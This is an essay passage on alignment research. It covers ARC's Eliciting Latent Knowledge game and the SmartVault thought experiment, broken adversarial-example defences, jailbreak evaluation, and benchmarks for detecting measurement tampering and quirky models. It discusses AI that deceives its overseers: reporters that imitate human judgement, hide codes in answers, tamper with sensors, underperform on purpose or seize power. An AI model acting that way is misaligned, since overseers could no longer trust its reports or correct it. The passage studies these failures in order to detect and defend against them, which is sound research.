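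### Attacking a system that does not exist

Millennium Challenge also partly tested a future force. Blue had weapons that were still in development in 2002, and it fired 67 more missile-defence interceptors than would have been available in 2007, even if the first batch had arrived a year early. Van Riper wrote that nobody should draw any conclusion from the success of Blue's missile defence. The controllers had assumed that the interceptors would exist and would work, so the exercise could not test either assumption.

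ARC's breaker also has to make assumptions about a future system, such as that it reasons with a Bayes net. Less depends on those assumptions being true, because one plausible case is enough to defeat the builder. Blue's sponsors needed their assumptions to be true because they wanted to show that their concept would succeed. A builder who defends a strategy by assuming that future networks will be easy to read is in the same position as Blue was with its interceptors.

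The NRC's tabletop drills are closer to ARC's game than the mock assaults are. Inspectors use the drills to decide where a site looks weak, then test at the site itself whether the guards do what the plan requires. ARC's players can look for weaknesses in an AI that nobody has built, but they cannot discover the equivalent of a guard who is slow to respond, a fault missing from the model of the site because nobody thought to include it.

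Alignment researchers could also now start keeping the people who probe a plan independent of those who want it to succeed. Millennium Challenge is a good argument for this separation, and in ARC's game the same person often has both roles.

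## The alignment game as played, from the 2021 report to 2026

ARC's researchers first played both sides of their game themselves, and most of their 2021 report describes those rounds. In the opening round, the builder trained a reporter on questions that people could answer correctly, and the breaker replied with the human simulator, a reporter that imitates human judgement. The builder then looked for training data on which it would give wrong answers.

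### Three attempts at better data

Christiano and colleagues began with a human operator, a trusted person who runs the SmartVault, tries to fool other people who are watching, and then labels the episode. Suppose the camera's software has 100 vulnerabilities that a person could find. The operator thinks of vulnerabilities 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around 9. An observer checks for 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates the observer gets this episode wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

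The breaker replied with a better simulator, which still does inference in the human's Bayes net but checks for all 100 vulnerabilities. The operator's plans also come from that net, so this reporter can detect them. It mislabels an episode only when the operator has also fooled the predictor, and then the direct translator is wrong too, so the two reporters get the same score in training. The simulator fails later, when the AI finds an attack that no person could have thought of, such as corrupting the computer's memory using physics that people do not understand.

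The second strategy uses AI assistants to teach people what they don't know. The assistants run experiments and explain the results, which enlarges the human's Bayes net before the operator starts work. The researchers assumed that these assistants would be honest, although nobody had a proven way to make them honest. The breaker replied that gradient descent may find useful patterns with much less computation than any process that must also explain them to people. For example, a model that predicts how proteins fold may take far less computation to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way. Training may therefore reach ARC's limit on extra computation before people have caught up with the predictor.

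The third strategy skipped the explanations and searched directly for the change to the human's Bayes net that would let people make the best predictions. People would then adopt the new net. But nothing in this search protects the parts of the net that people use to think about diamonds and robbers, and the best-predicting net may have no such parts, which would be an ontology mismatch. People who adopted that net could predict the footage very well and still be unable to say whether the diamond was in the room.

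Christiano and his co-authors compared this to receiving the code of the simulation we live in, along with a program that turns its output into video. People might need years to work out which parts of the code correspond to everyday objects, although the right answer could be obvious once found. They wanted a procedure that would recognise the right correspondence for any Bayes net, but did not have one. They worried more about messy mismatches, in which the AI's internal steps resemble nothing a person would call a concept, than about the easier-to-picture case of an AI that thinks in atoms. They could not tell whether this problem made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK.

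These rounds made progress on the question by moving the difficulty from human mistakes, which more effort might reduce, to missing concepts that better labels cannot supply.

### Penalties on the bad reporter

The builder next looked inside the reporter. Training would minimise the sum

errors on questions + λ × penalty

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Both reporters answer every training question correctly, so the penalty alone decides between them.

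One candidate was a penalty on complexity. The human simulator has to model how people reason, whereas the direct translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's variables to human ones. However, the dictionary grows with the predictor, and the model of human reasoning does not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the simulator takes 10 million parameters and the translator takes 10 for each of the predictor's variables. With 100,000 variables, the translator needs 1 million parameters, so the penalty favours it. With 10 million variables, it needs 100 million, and the penalty favours the simulator.

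A penalty on computation time looked better, because the simulator must run the human's inference to answer even one question, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. But looking things up also becomes slow in a very large net, so the outcome depends on how hard the human's inference is. Some inferences, such as decoding an encrypted message, are impossibly hard, but they don't separate the two because the translator would fail on them too. The breaker wins if the simulator can answer every other training question quickly. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample less discouraging than the earlier ones, and left open whether a clever choice of questions would make honesty the faster option.

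Another proposal was to penalise reporters that rely on results the predictor computes late. A theft happens before the footage that conceals it, so an honest reporter should be able to answer sooner. The breaker described a robber who first rigs the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can tell what people will believe but not yet whether the diamond will go, so the dishonest answer is available first.

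The last penalty was for answers that looked inconsistent across many episodes. The breaker suggested that a reporter might learn to look consistent, an argument the three authors called far from watertight. By this stage the breaker relied on extra assumptions to win, such as an enormous predictor and easy human inference. Each assumption is possible, which is enough under ARC's rules, but nobody had estimated how likely they were to all be true at once.

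### The 2022 contest

ARC then paid outsiders to play the builder. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy that survived every counterexample published so far. Entrants could win without solving ELK if the breaker needed a new counterexample to defeat their proposal. The top prize was for a proposal that ARC had not considered and that either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break. The rules also described the breaker's most general tactic, which is to suppose that the model does exactly what its loss function rewards.

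The requirements became stricter as proposals came in. Some early proposals relied on further sensors or experiments to expose tampering afterwards, and ARC answered these in *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*. Later proposals had to handle a case where the AI has replaced the camera and controls with a convincing simulation, so that no further test would reveal the tampering.

In the first round, ARC judged 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. Holden Karnofsky would have received $15,000 if he had not been on ARC's board. By the end of the contest, ARC had received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, made up of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. The average prize, excluding honourable mentions, was therefore about $7,800, and nobody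 won the $50,000.

ARC grouped about 90% of the submissions into families and published a counterexample to each. The main ones were:

| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | The reporter uses that state as a random seed and picks any world that a human would find possible |
| Penalise reporters that are useful for predicting human beliefs | The reporter is a human simulator in scrambled form |
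| Reward answers that help a second AI | The reporter hides a code in its wording, or in answers that people cannot check |
| Require similar internal states to give similar answers | The predictor stores facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change |
| Limit how much of the predictor the reporter may read | Less information is needed to tell what people will believe than to tell what is true |
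| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | The most compact summary is itself a record of what people would believe |
| Use the reporter to make "what if" changes to the predictor | The reporter treats a tiny change as a coded request and invents consistent answers |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | A predictor adds a second, unrelated way of predicting, for which a human simulator is simpler |

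The scrambled simulator comes directly from cryptography. If indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, a human simulator can take a form that nobody can feasibly adapt to any other task, so a test that checks whether it is useful for other tasks will not detect it. ARC noted that much simpler scrambling would defeat the actual proposals.

Most submissions explored approaches that ARC had already considered, and ARC admitted that it had underestimated this overlap. The overlap may mean that there are few natural ideas and that ARC had found most of them. It is weaker evidence of this than the same overlap among 197 independent attempts would be, because the entrants had started from ARC's report and the rules steered them towards penalties on a model's internal structure.

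ARC also wrote the counterexamples and judged the entries, so an entrant who thought a counterexample implausible could only argue with ARC. It acknowledged many "fuzzy judgment calls" and slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. By contrast, when Castryck and Decru broke SIKE in NIST's contest, they recovered a key that anyone could check. ARC's contest did help to find researchers. Jacob Hilton, who won $10,000 for one proposal and shared $5,000 for another, is now ARC's vice-president of research.

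### The forecasts and the outcome

In the 2021 report, Christiano gave ELK about a 50% chance of being solvable in the worst case, and a 25% chance of progress within a year major enough to change the researchers' whole picture of the problem. He and his co-authors hoped to be much closer by the end of 2022 to solving it, or at least to understanding what makes it difficult.

The first forecast is still unresolved. Nobody has found a strategy that meets ARC's standard, and the impossibility theorem by Friedl and his co-authors concerns feedback on a model's answers, which ARC already doubted would be enough. The 25% forecast is difficult to score because Christiano did not define major progress. ARC did have a substantially new approach by the end of 2022, but the problem remained unsolved. Even if this does not count as major progress, a 25% forecast would not show poor judgement. The report's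 expectation that the game would continue to produce "rapid incremental progress" has held up less well, since ARC soon stopped concentrating on penalties for reporters.

### Looking for the reason behind an answer

The new approach used heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity without proof. The estimate starts from the presumption that events are independent and is revised when someone points out a connection between them. ARC came to describe making this presumption precise as a problem central to its work on ELK.

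The game of life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, and a glider is a pattern of five switched-on cells that travels diagonally. In an example from ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life*, scientists who know none of this have two sensors, A and B, which each fire on 0.1% of time steps. If the sensors were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.1% × 0.1% = 0.0001% of steps. The observed rate is 0.01%, a hundred times as high.

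A better argument adds that the starting grid has about a 0.004% chance of containing a glider at any given cell, and that a glider passing A on the right path reaches B 100 steps later. This brings the estimate within a factor of three. It also provides a test for single cases. If a glider formed and nothing blocked it, the glider caused the signal, and otherwise something else did.

In the SmartVault, the training footage shows a diamond because a diamond is there. If a new forecast shows one because somebody rigged the camera, that explanation no longer applies, and a detector could flag the forecast. Nobody would have to translate the AI's concepts into human ones, which ontology mismatch had made difficult.

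ARC's researchers found two problems with this plan as well. First, the detector responds to anything unusual, so it is not yet an honest reporter. A machine that emits gliders would set it off even though the gliders are real. Second, every new case has some rare feature. Someone could split the explanation into one part for cases with that feature and another for cases without it, then discard the first part. The rest would still explain nearly all the training data but not the new case, so the detector would flag everything. ARC had ideas for preventing this but did not know whether they would work.

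In *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* (Hilton, 2025), ARC recommended a series of posts by its former researcher David Matolcsi on such difficulties. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's account of the agenda, described anomaly detection as mostly deprioritized. Nobody had turned the hope behind it into a well-defined conjecture.

### Competing with sampling

By then ARC had a more concrete target, which Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) set out in *Competing with sampling*. Suppose a detector labels each of a model's outputs 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if not. Developers want to know the probability of a 1 and to train the model until that probability is tiny. The usual method is to run the model on many random inputs and count the 1s, but this doesn't work when catastrophic outputs are so rare that none appear in the sample.

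Knowing the structure of the computation can help enormously. Suppose the detector outputs 1 only if three things happen together, each with a probability of one in a million. If they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Counting catastrophes directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but about a million for each event, or 3 million in all, give a rough estimate of the three separate probabilities. (Very rough, since a million samples have a 37% chance of missing a one-in-a-million event altogether. A hundred million for each would give a good estimate and still be trivial by comparison.)

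This calculation depends on the three events being independent. If whatever causes the first event also causes the other two, the probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher. A model that chose when to misbehave could well link the events this way, so an estimator has to derive independence from the model's workings rather than assume it.

ARC calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles the behaviour already seen. *A Mike's-Eye View* illustrates this with the numbers up to 2³⁰, each scored +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose a random sample of 1,000 numbers contains 530 with an even count, so the sample's scores add up to 60. Ordinary sampling divides 60 by 1,000 and estimates the average score as 0.06. The mechanistic method presumes that the scores outside the sample cancel out, so it divides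 60 by 2³⁰ and gets about 0.00000006, which is much closer to the truth.

The first substantial result came in May 2026, when *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) reported a method for estimating the average output of a simple type of neural network with random weights. The method tracks the mean, spread and finer statistics of the signals from one layer to the next, instead of running the network. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. It did even better on rare events, sometimes estimating probabilities of 1/(100N) to within 30% with roughly the computation needed for N samples. That many samples would have had about a 1% chance of including such an event.

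These networks were untrained. Hilton compares the result to part of the base case of a proof by induction, and expects the inductive step, which must account for what training adds, to be much harder. According to *A Mike's-Eye View*, ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem involving what training adds.

The new target also relaxes the worst-case standard. ARC conjectures that mechanistic estimates can at least match sampling on average over random networks, and hopes to turn worst cases into average ones by describing the structure that training has added. Obfuscation is an obstacle here too, because it could hide that structure from anyone who reads only the finished weights, so ARC plans to watch the whole training process and record structure as it appears. The day-to-day work now looks much like ordinary mathematics, with conjectures, theorems and numerical tests,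 and a calculation can show that a researcher's argument is wrong.

The original problem remains, however. Neyman and colleagues grant that a model smarter than the catastrophe detector could fool it, and they mostly leave that difficulty for later. Even an excellent estimate of how often the detector will raise the alarm provides little information about the catastrophes it misses.

### Christiano's return

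Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, after government work on AI safety. He also joined the board and safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, meaning that developers could no longer get competitive work from it without a takeover. He argues that most current methods might fail together because they depend on how training happens to generalise or on people recognising malicious behaviour. Other researchers could then gain months or years, and he wants a different approach to be ready for that time.

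ARC's plan assumes that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour. Christiano thinks the first assumption is very likely true, but gives the second a less than even chance. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time, and estimates that its work might cut the risk of a takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. In the discussion below the post, he conceded that ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard.

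A reader there asked how an explanation too complex for people to read could reveal that a chess-playing AI had decided not to play well. Christiano answered that the explanation would never report this in words, but that the estimated chance of winning would be lower in games where the AI was not trying. He said developers could detect attempts to seize power the same way, by asking for the probability that an investigation would find something terribly wrong and seeing it jump. The exception he noted was a takeover that no investigation would notice. He said that handling it would require referring to the causes of people's observations and not just to the observations. The SmartVault example had posed the same problem five years earlier.

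AI models increasingly do ARC's technical work, and the organisation is hiring someone to automate more of it. The models would probably be more useful as breakers than as builders at first, because people can check a counterexample more easily than a claim that none exists. Christiano worries that AI systems' conceptual research may remain "slop" tuned to look good in the short term, and that people may struggle to judge it quickly enough.

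He thinks there is a significant chance that, if ARC's bets fail, ARC will find out within six to twelve months. In November he told Patel that, without a slowdown, there was a one in three chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. On those estimates, ARC may learn that its plan does not work when there is little time left to try another.

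## Tests of defences against altered images

ARC now tries to replace arguments about plausible stories with quantities its researchers can calculate. People who study image classifiers, the neural networks that label pictures, took a similar step about a decade ago. They had a vague worry that tiny changes to a picture can fool a network, and they turned it into a game with an exact limit on the attacker, much as cryptographers do. Their results are a fair test of how much a security definition helps to secure a neural network.

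The worry dates from 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues took pictures that a leading network labelled correctly and changed them so slightly that people could hardly see a difference. The network then mislabelled them. Researchers call a picture altered this way an adversarial example.

### The pixel game

A computer stores a colour picture as a list of numbers from 0 to 255, three for each pixel. Under the usual threat model, the attacker receives a picture x with the correct label y and may change every number by at most a fixed amount ε. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, ε is usually 8, or about 3% of the full range. The attacker looks for the change δ that achieves

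max L(θ, x + δ, y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every number i in the list

where θ stands for the network's parameters and L is the loss. The attacker wins if the network mislabels x + δ, and usually knows θ, which matches Shannon's assumption that the enemy knows the system. A network's robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that it still labels correctly under attack.

Attackers normally search for δ by gradient ascent, changing the picture in small steps to raise the loss. This search can miss the best δ. Finding it is NP-hard in general, as Gilmer, Adams and colleagues noted in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), and no known fast method always works. A published robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, which a stronger attack can lower. Although the definition specified exactly what a defence had to do, there was no easy way to check whether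 a defence met it.

### Defences that hid the way in

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, retested nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them relied mainly on making the gradient useless to an attacker. Some used steps with no slope, some added randomness, and some passed the image through so many stages of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded. Adversarial examples still existed, but the usual search could no longer find them. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly.

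The defences' inventors had mostly run standard attacks, seen them fail, and concluded that the defences worked. One team tested a randomised defence with only a single gradient step. Another dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues then carried it out.

The obvious remedy was to test each defence with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for that defence. The share of papers that did so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Even so, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), using only well-known techniques.

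| Defence | Robust accuracy reported | On retesting | What misled the inventors | Retested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding each colour value as a row of 0s and 1s, plus adversarial training | 80% | 30% | Their search coped badly with the coded values | Athalye and colleagues |
| Cleaning the picture with a second network | 46% | 9% | They thought an attack on the whole system too hard to compute | Athalye and colleagues |
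| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% | They tried only a few fixed random patterns | Athalye and colleagues |
| Keeping only the strongest signals in each layer, plus adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% | They ran short searches on a function full of sudden jumps | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Many networks combined by an error-correcting code | 57% | under 5% | Unstable arithmetic spoiled the gradient | Tramèr and colleagues |
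| A separate detector for each class | 30% | 11% | Their search pursued more than an attacker needs | Tramèr and colleagues |

Some of the original papers contained results that should have raised doubts about their defences. The paper that introduced the error-correcting defence reported nearly 40% accuracy against an attacker who could change every pixel value by up to half the full range. Such an attacker can turn any picture into the same plain grey square, so no defence can do much better than guessing. The paper nevertheless said that accuracy fell rapidly to near zero, and cited this as evidence that the defence was genuine.

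Athalye and colleagues listed five such signs, including a random search that succeeds where a gradient search fails. Other researchers began to treat the list as a test that a defence could pass. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected that the five signs do not cover every case, so their absence proves little.

Many of the inventors in the 2020 study had made a similar mistake by reusing an adaptive attack that had defeated an earlier defence, without working out how to change it for their own. But Tramèr and colleagues thought the inventors of the table's last defence had done everything right, and at first expected that defence to hold.

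Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they tested, each of which had passed review at a leading conference. They chose the defences before knowing the results and reported every one, but they chose them to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not an estimate of how often defences fail. The inventors had acted as both builder and breaker, as ARC's researchers often do. They knew they should attack their own work, and most tried, but Tramèr's team did it far better. The team were outsiders and also among the most experienced attackers in the field, so the study cannot show how much of their success came from independence and how much from skill.

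### Training against the attacker

Athalye and colleagues could not weaken the claims made for adversarial training, in which a network learns from pictures that an attacker has already altered. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as a single formula:

min over θ of the average of [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

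At each training step, a gradient search alters the pictures to raise the loss, and the network's parameters then change to lower the loss on the altered pictures. The defence isn't designed to hide the gradient, which may be why it lasted.

Mądry and colleagues assumed that attackers were limited to searches that use gradients, and compared this to cryptographers' assumption that attackers are limited to feasible computation. They started searches from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and found that nearly all reached about the same loss. This suggested that a cleverer gradient search would not do much better, but it is an observation about particular networks and is not supported by a reduction.

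Their CIFAR-10 network scored 87.3% on ordinary pictures and 45.8% under the strongest attack they tried. The same design scored 95.2% on ordinary pictures with ordinary training, so the defence lowered accuracy on those pictures by 7.9 percentage points.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, has since ranked such defences. Its organisers restrict entry for defences that use randomness or run a search of their own, because these often obstruct gradient attacks without making a network much more robust. They also invite adaptive attacks, in case entrants fit their defences to the standard test. In a copy of the CIFAR-10 table from about 2024, reproduced in *Initial Query* on Nicholas Carlini's website, the top network has 71.07% robust accuracy and 93.27% ordinary accuracy. That network had trained with 50 million extra synthetic pictures, but it failed on nearly three pictures in ten after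 changes that people barely notice. The record has probably risen since.

### A certificate, with numbers

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, wanted a proof instead of a record of failed attacks. Their method makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, lets a network label them all, and adopts the most common label. It measures a change by its length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the network gives the winning label with probability at least p, where p is above one half, then no change shorter than

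R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the network labels 98,000 of 100,000 noisy copies "dog". The true probability might be slightly lower than 98%, but with 99.9% confidence it is at least 97.86%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9786) is about 2.026, R is about 1.01.

The proof is based on the network that would be easiest to fool. Any change to the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The worst network has a flat boundary between "dog" and everything else, and the worst change moves the cloud straight across it. A change of length 0.5 could then reduce the share of "dog" labels from 97.86% to about 85%, and a change of length 1.01 could reduce it to 50%, the point at which the result is about to change. Every other network does at least as well. Like a reduction in cryptography, the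 theorem covers attacks that nobody has invented, but it needs no hardness assumption.

However, the guarantee covers only small changes. A change of length 1 is enough to alter 1,000 pixels by 8 each. Altering all 150,528 numbers in a 224-by-224-pixel colour picture by 8, as the pixel game allows, makes a change of length 12. The certificate also guarantees only that the label will stay the same, and the label may be wrong.

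On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' best network for changes of length 1 gave a correct and certified label to 37% of pictures, and labelled 57% of unaltered pictures correctly. For the best network at length 3, the figures were 12% and 44%. Each certificate took 110 seconds to compute. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later versions that cover differently shaped sets of changes, and several negative results about the method.

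### Who would attack like this?

Gilmer and colleagues accepted that researchers could study small pixel changes well or badly, but doubted that this work had much to do with security. They looked for a real system whose attackers would need to make changes nobody could notice, and found none. Spammers make their images from scratch. People who stream a boxing match illegally can crop the video or add a border, because their viewers don't mind. The usual example in the literature was a subtly altered stop sign that fools a self-driving car, but a vandal could cover the sign with a bag or knock it over, and cars have to cope with missing signs anyway.

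An attacker can also submit unaltered pictures until the network gets one wrong. Many defences make this easier because they lower accuracy on unaltered pictures. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network mislabels about one in eight of them, compared with one in 21 for the same design with ordinary training.

Mądry's group had also trained a network to read handwritten digits, and by 2018 no one had yet broken it under the rules of the pixel game. Gilmer and colleagues left the digits alone and altered the background as much as they liked. People could still read every digit, but the network's accuracy fell to zero. When the researchers instead drew random lines across the pictures, they typically needed only six tries to cause an error.

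Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with part of it. He argued that the frequency of errors on ordinary pictures matters less for security than whether an attacker can easily find an error and repeat it. The right balance between ordinary accuracy and resistance to attack then depends on how often attackers are present. In one comparison, a defended network was worth its loss of ordinary accuracy if an attacker was present at least 7.1% of the time.

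*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives a reason to study the game that does not depend on attackers. Small changes can reduce a network to random guessing even on tasks where it normally outperforms people, so robustness measures something that ordinary accuracy misses. This is a good scientific reason, but it does not answer a criticism about security. Companies seem to have shared Gilmer's doubts. *Ares* (2022) cites a survey in which most organisations had heard of adversarial examples but found the subject "futuristic".

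The best reply is that resistance to tiny changes is necessary for security, though not sufficient. ARC defends its tidy Bayes nets on similar grounds. This argument justifies rejecting a proposal that fails in a simple case, but it is a weaker reason to spend years trying to solve that case. Goodfellow and two colleagues had proposed the pixel game as a toy problem, hoping its solution would carry over to other problems. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the best solutions train directly for the game's own score and do not seem to carry over.

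The definition therefore made it possible to measure progress, at least roughly, from 45.8% in 2017 to 71.07% a few years later, but that improvement is weak evidence of how a network would fare against a spammer. If ARC ever finds a strategy that yields an honest reporter for every Bayes net, it will likewise face the question of whether that success carries over to real networks.

### Language models without a definition

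Attacks on language models provide a rough comparison, because many of the same researchers work on them but have no agreed definition of success. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this has made the field's problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. Carlini and Tramèr, two of the paper's four authors, had helped to break the image defences.

Success is harder to define for a jailbreak, where a user words a request to get past a model's safeguards, than in the pixel game, where the attacker wins if the label is wrong. A jailbreak succeeds if the answer is "harmful", a word with no formal definition. Even people have trouble judging this, since few could tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. Jailbreaks also have no counterpart to ε, because any text might draw out a harmful answer. Without some limit, a user who asks the model to repeat a harmful passage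 has technically succeeded, although this reveals no new weakness.

Attacks are also harder to find in text, because text changes one word or symbol at a time and gradients are a poor guide. Rando and colleagues reported that people still found stronger attacks than automated methods did. Adversarial training needs a good supply of strong attacks, and because these are hard to find, developers mostly train against attacks they already know.

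Researchers often use a second language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Some of these judges count any answer except a refusal as a success, even if the answer is harmless. A defence that filters answers much as the judge does can score almost perfectly even though it misses some attacks, because the judge misses the same ones. A model that refuses every request would look perfectly safe but be useless. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a later team may be unable to reproduce a result.

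"Unlearning" used to mean removing one training example so completely that nobody could distinguish the resulting model from one that had never seen it. That definition was precise, and researchers found methods that met it exactly. Developers now want a model to forget everything dangerous about bioweapons but keep its knowledge of biology. Nobody has an exact test for that, partly because the dangerous and harmless facts overlap.

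Rando and colleagues consider the objection that newer models are harder to attack. They accept that this may be true for typical attacks, but say resistance to the worst attacks has barely improved. Another objection is that the field has finally moved from toy problems to real ones, as Gilmer and colleagues asked.

They answer by separating two reasons for doing the research. A vague but alarming attack is enough to warn people about a real danger. To advance understanding, they recommend narrow, exact problems like the pixel game, which they still consider largely unsolved. They argue that researchers who cannot make progress on those have little hope with vaguer ones. This seems right, but the digit network is a reason to doubt that success on a narrow problem would be enough.

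## Whether trained models show the failures imagined on paper

The failures in ARC's 2021 report on the SmartVault were thought experiments. Researchers have since built small versions of some of them, and AI agents have begun to produce others unprompted. These results can support a failure story to different degrees. A model may fail in the way the story describes but for a different reason. Even if the cause matches, the failure may be so easy to detect that it doesn't defeat the training strategy at issue.

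Some of ARC's stories remain untestable, because an experimenter cannot mark a reporter's answers without knowing the right ones. Researchers can test whether a model conceals a fact that people know, or earns approval by making a bad result look good, but not whether it would report knowledge beyond all human concepts. The usual compromise is to let a method learn only from easy questions and then test it on hard ones, using answers that the experimenter has held back.

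### A diamond in a Python list

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), an early attempt, rebuilt the SmartVault in thousands of short Python programs. In each program, a list representing the vault starts out holding a "Diamond" object, and a protector and a robber each take a few actions. Three measurements then give the hardness of the vault's hardest object, the shine of its shiniest, and whether its printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one program, the protector overwrites the code that reports shine and description, and the robber then removes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, so all three measurements wrongly indicate that the diamond is safe.

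The researchers split the programs much as ARC's builder would. In 5,000 trusted programs, every action was too simple to fake all three measurements. The other 20,000 programs were untrusted, and in a tenth of them the diamond was gone although all three measurements were positive. The researchers trained a small language model to predict the measurements. The task was to turn this model into a detector of real diamonds without using the diamond's location in any untrusted program.

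Roger and his co-authors scored detectors by AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen real success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. They built three more datasets on the same plan:

| Dataset | Measurements | How a fake success arises | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Hardness, shine and description | Decoys and altered code | Four techniques beat the simple methods |
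| Stories about an AI with a profit target | What an auditor would learn from the bank and its records | The AI forges the bank's website | The best technique was far from perfect |
| Instructions for revising a text | Whether the revised text has joy, predictions and a film reference | Other instructions add similar features | The best technique beat the simple methods but fell well short of the ceiling |
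| Computer functions | Test cases | A wrong function happens to pass them all | No technique helped much |

The simple methods included the builder's opening strategy of training only on easy cases. On the stories, these methods either failed to separate real successes from fake ones or tended to rank the fakes higher. A detector trained on the true answers was almost perfect on the same stories, so the task was not too hard for the model.

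This supports the breaker's claim that good performance on easy cases need not extend to hard ones. The failed detectors were not necessarily human simulators, however, since they may have relied on some other feature of the easy stories.

The best technique on the stories used cases where the measurements disagree, which usually means something odd has happened. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers), to recognise these cases, hoping it would also flag cases where tampering had falsified every measurement. The diamond result is harder to interpret because Roger and colleagues write in the main text that no technique came close to a detector trained on the true answers, but their summary table shows four that did.

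The researchers also wrote the tampering themselves instead of training an AI that tampers, so their benchmark tests whether a detector would work but not whether trained models would tamper.

### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model can hold the right answer internally while giving a wrong one. They trained eight language models on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. In the addition set, a model prompted with Bob's name accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it rejects 23 + 45 = 68 and accepts 23 + 45 = 78.

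The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. During training, "what is true" and "what the model will answer" always coincide, as they do for ARC's two reporters, but they differ on Bob's questions.

The probes mostly tracked the correct answers. A probe trained to give Bob's answers scored an AUROC of 0.53 against the correct answers, and one trained on the truth in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best probe trained only on Alice's easy questions reached 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, about 75% of the way from the lower score to the higher. When the questions did not get harder, the best method recovered 89% of the gap. Results were also better on more capable models, which is encouraging for the use of probes on stronger systems.

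This is the builder's best experimental evidence so far, but it has limits. The probes worked well in the middle layers of the networks, but in later layers some of them reproduced the model's wrong answers, so a developer would have to pick the right layer. The choice of method also mattered. When Mallen and colleagues varied the wording of the prompts for one model, the share of the gap recovered by their best method fell from 87% to 83%, while another method's share fell from 67% to about zero.

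A breaker can also object that the experiments made the truth unusually easy to find. Each model had just learned to answer the same kind of question correctly, and whether it did so depended on a single name. By contrast, nobody will have trained the SmartVault's predictor to say that a diamond is gone when the camera still shows one.

Mallen and colleagues also tested an idea that ARC took up in 2022, flagging answers that the model produces in an unusual way. Their detector, given only Alice's easy questions in advance, distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an AUROC of 0.95. It was weaker on the sets of questions where the models had barely learned Bob's mistakes, so it probably responded at least partly to the change in how the models reached their answers. If it had responded only to the name Bob, it should have done equally well on every set.

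### A reporter that reads activations

A probe answers one fixed question, whereas ARC wanted a reporter that people could ask anything. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer ordinary English questions about them. They used about a million training examples, with questions about whether a statement was true or a review was positive, what instructions the model had received, and which words came just before or after the ones that produced the activations.

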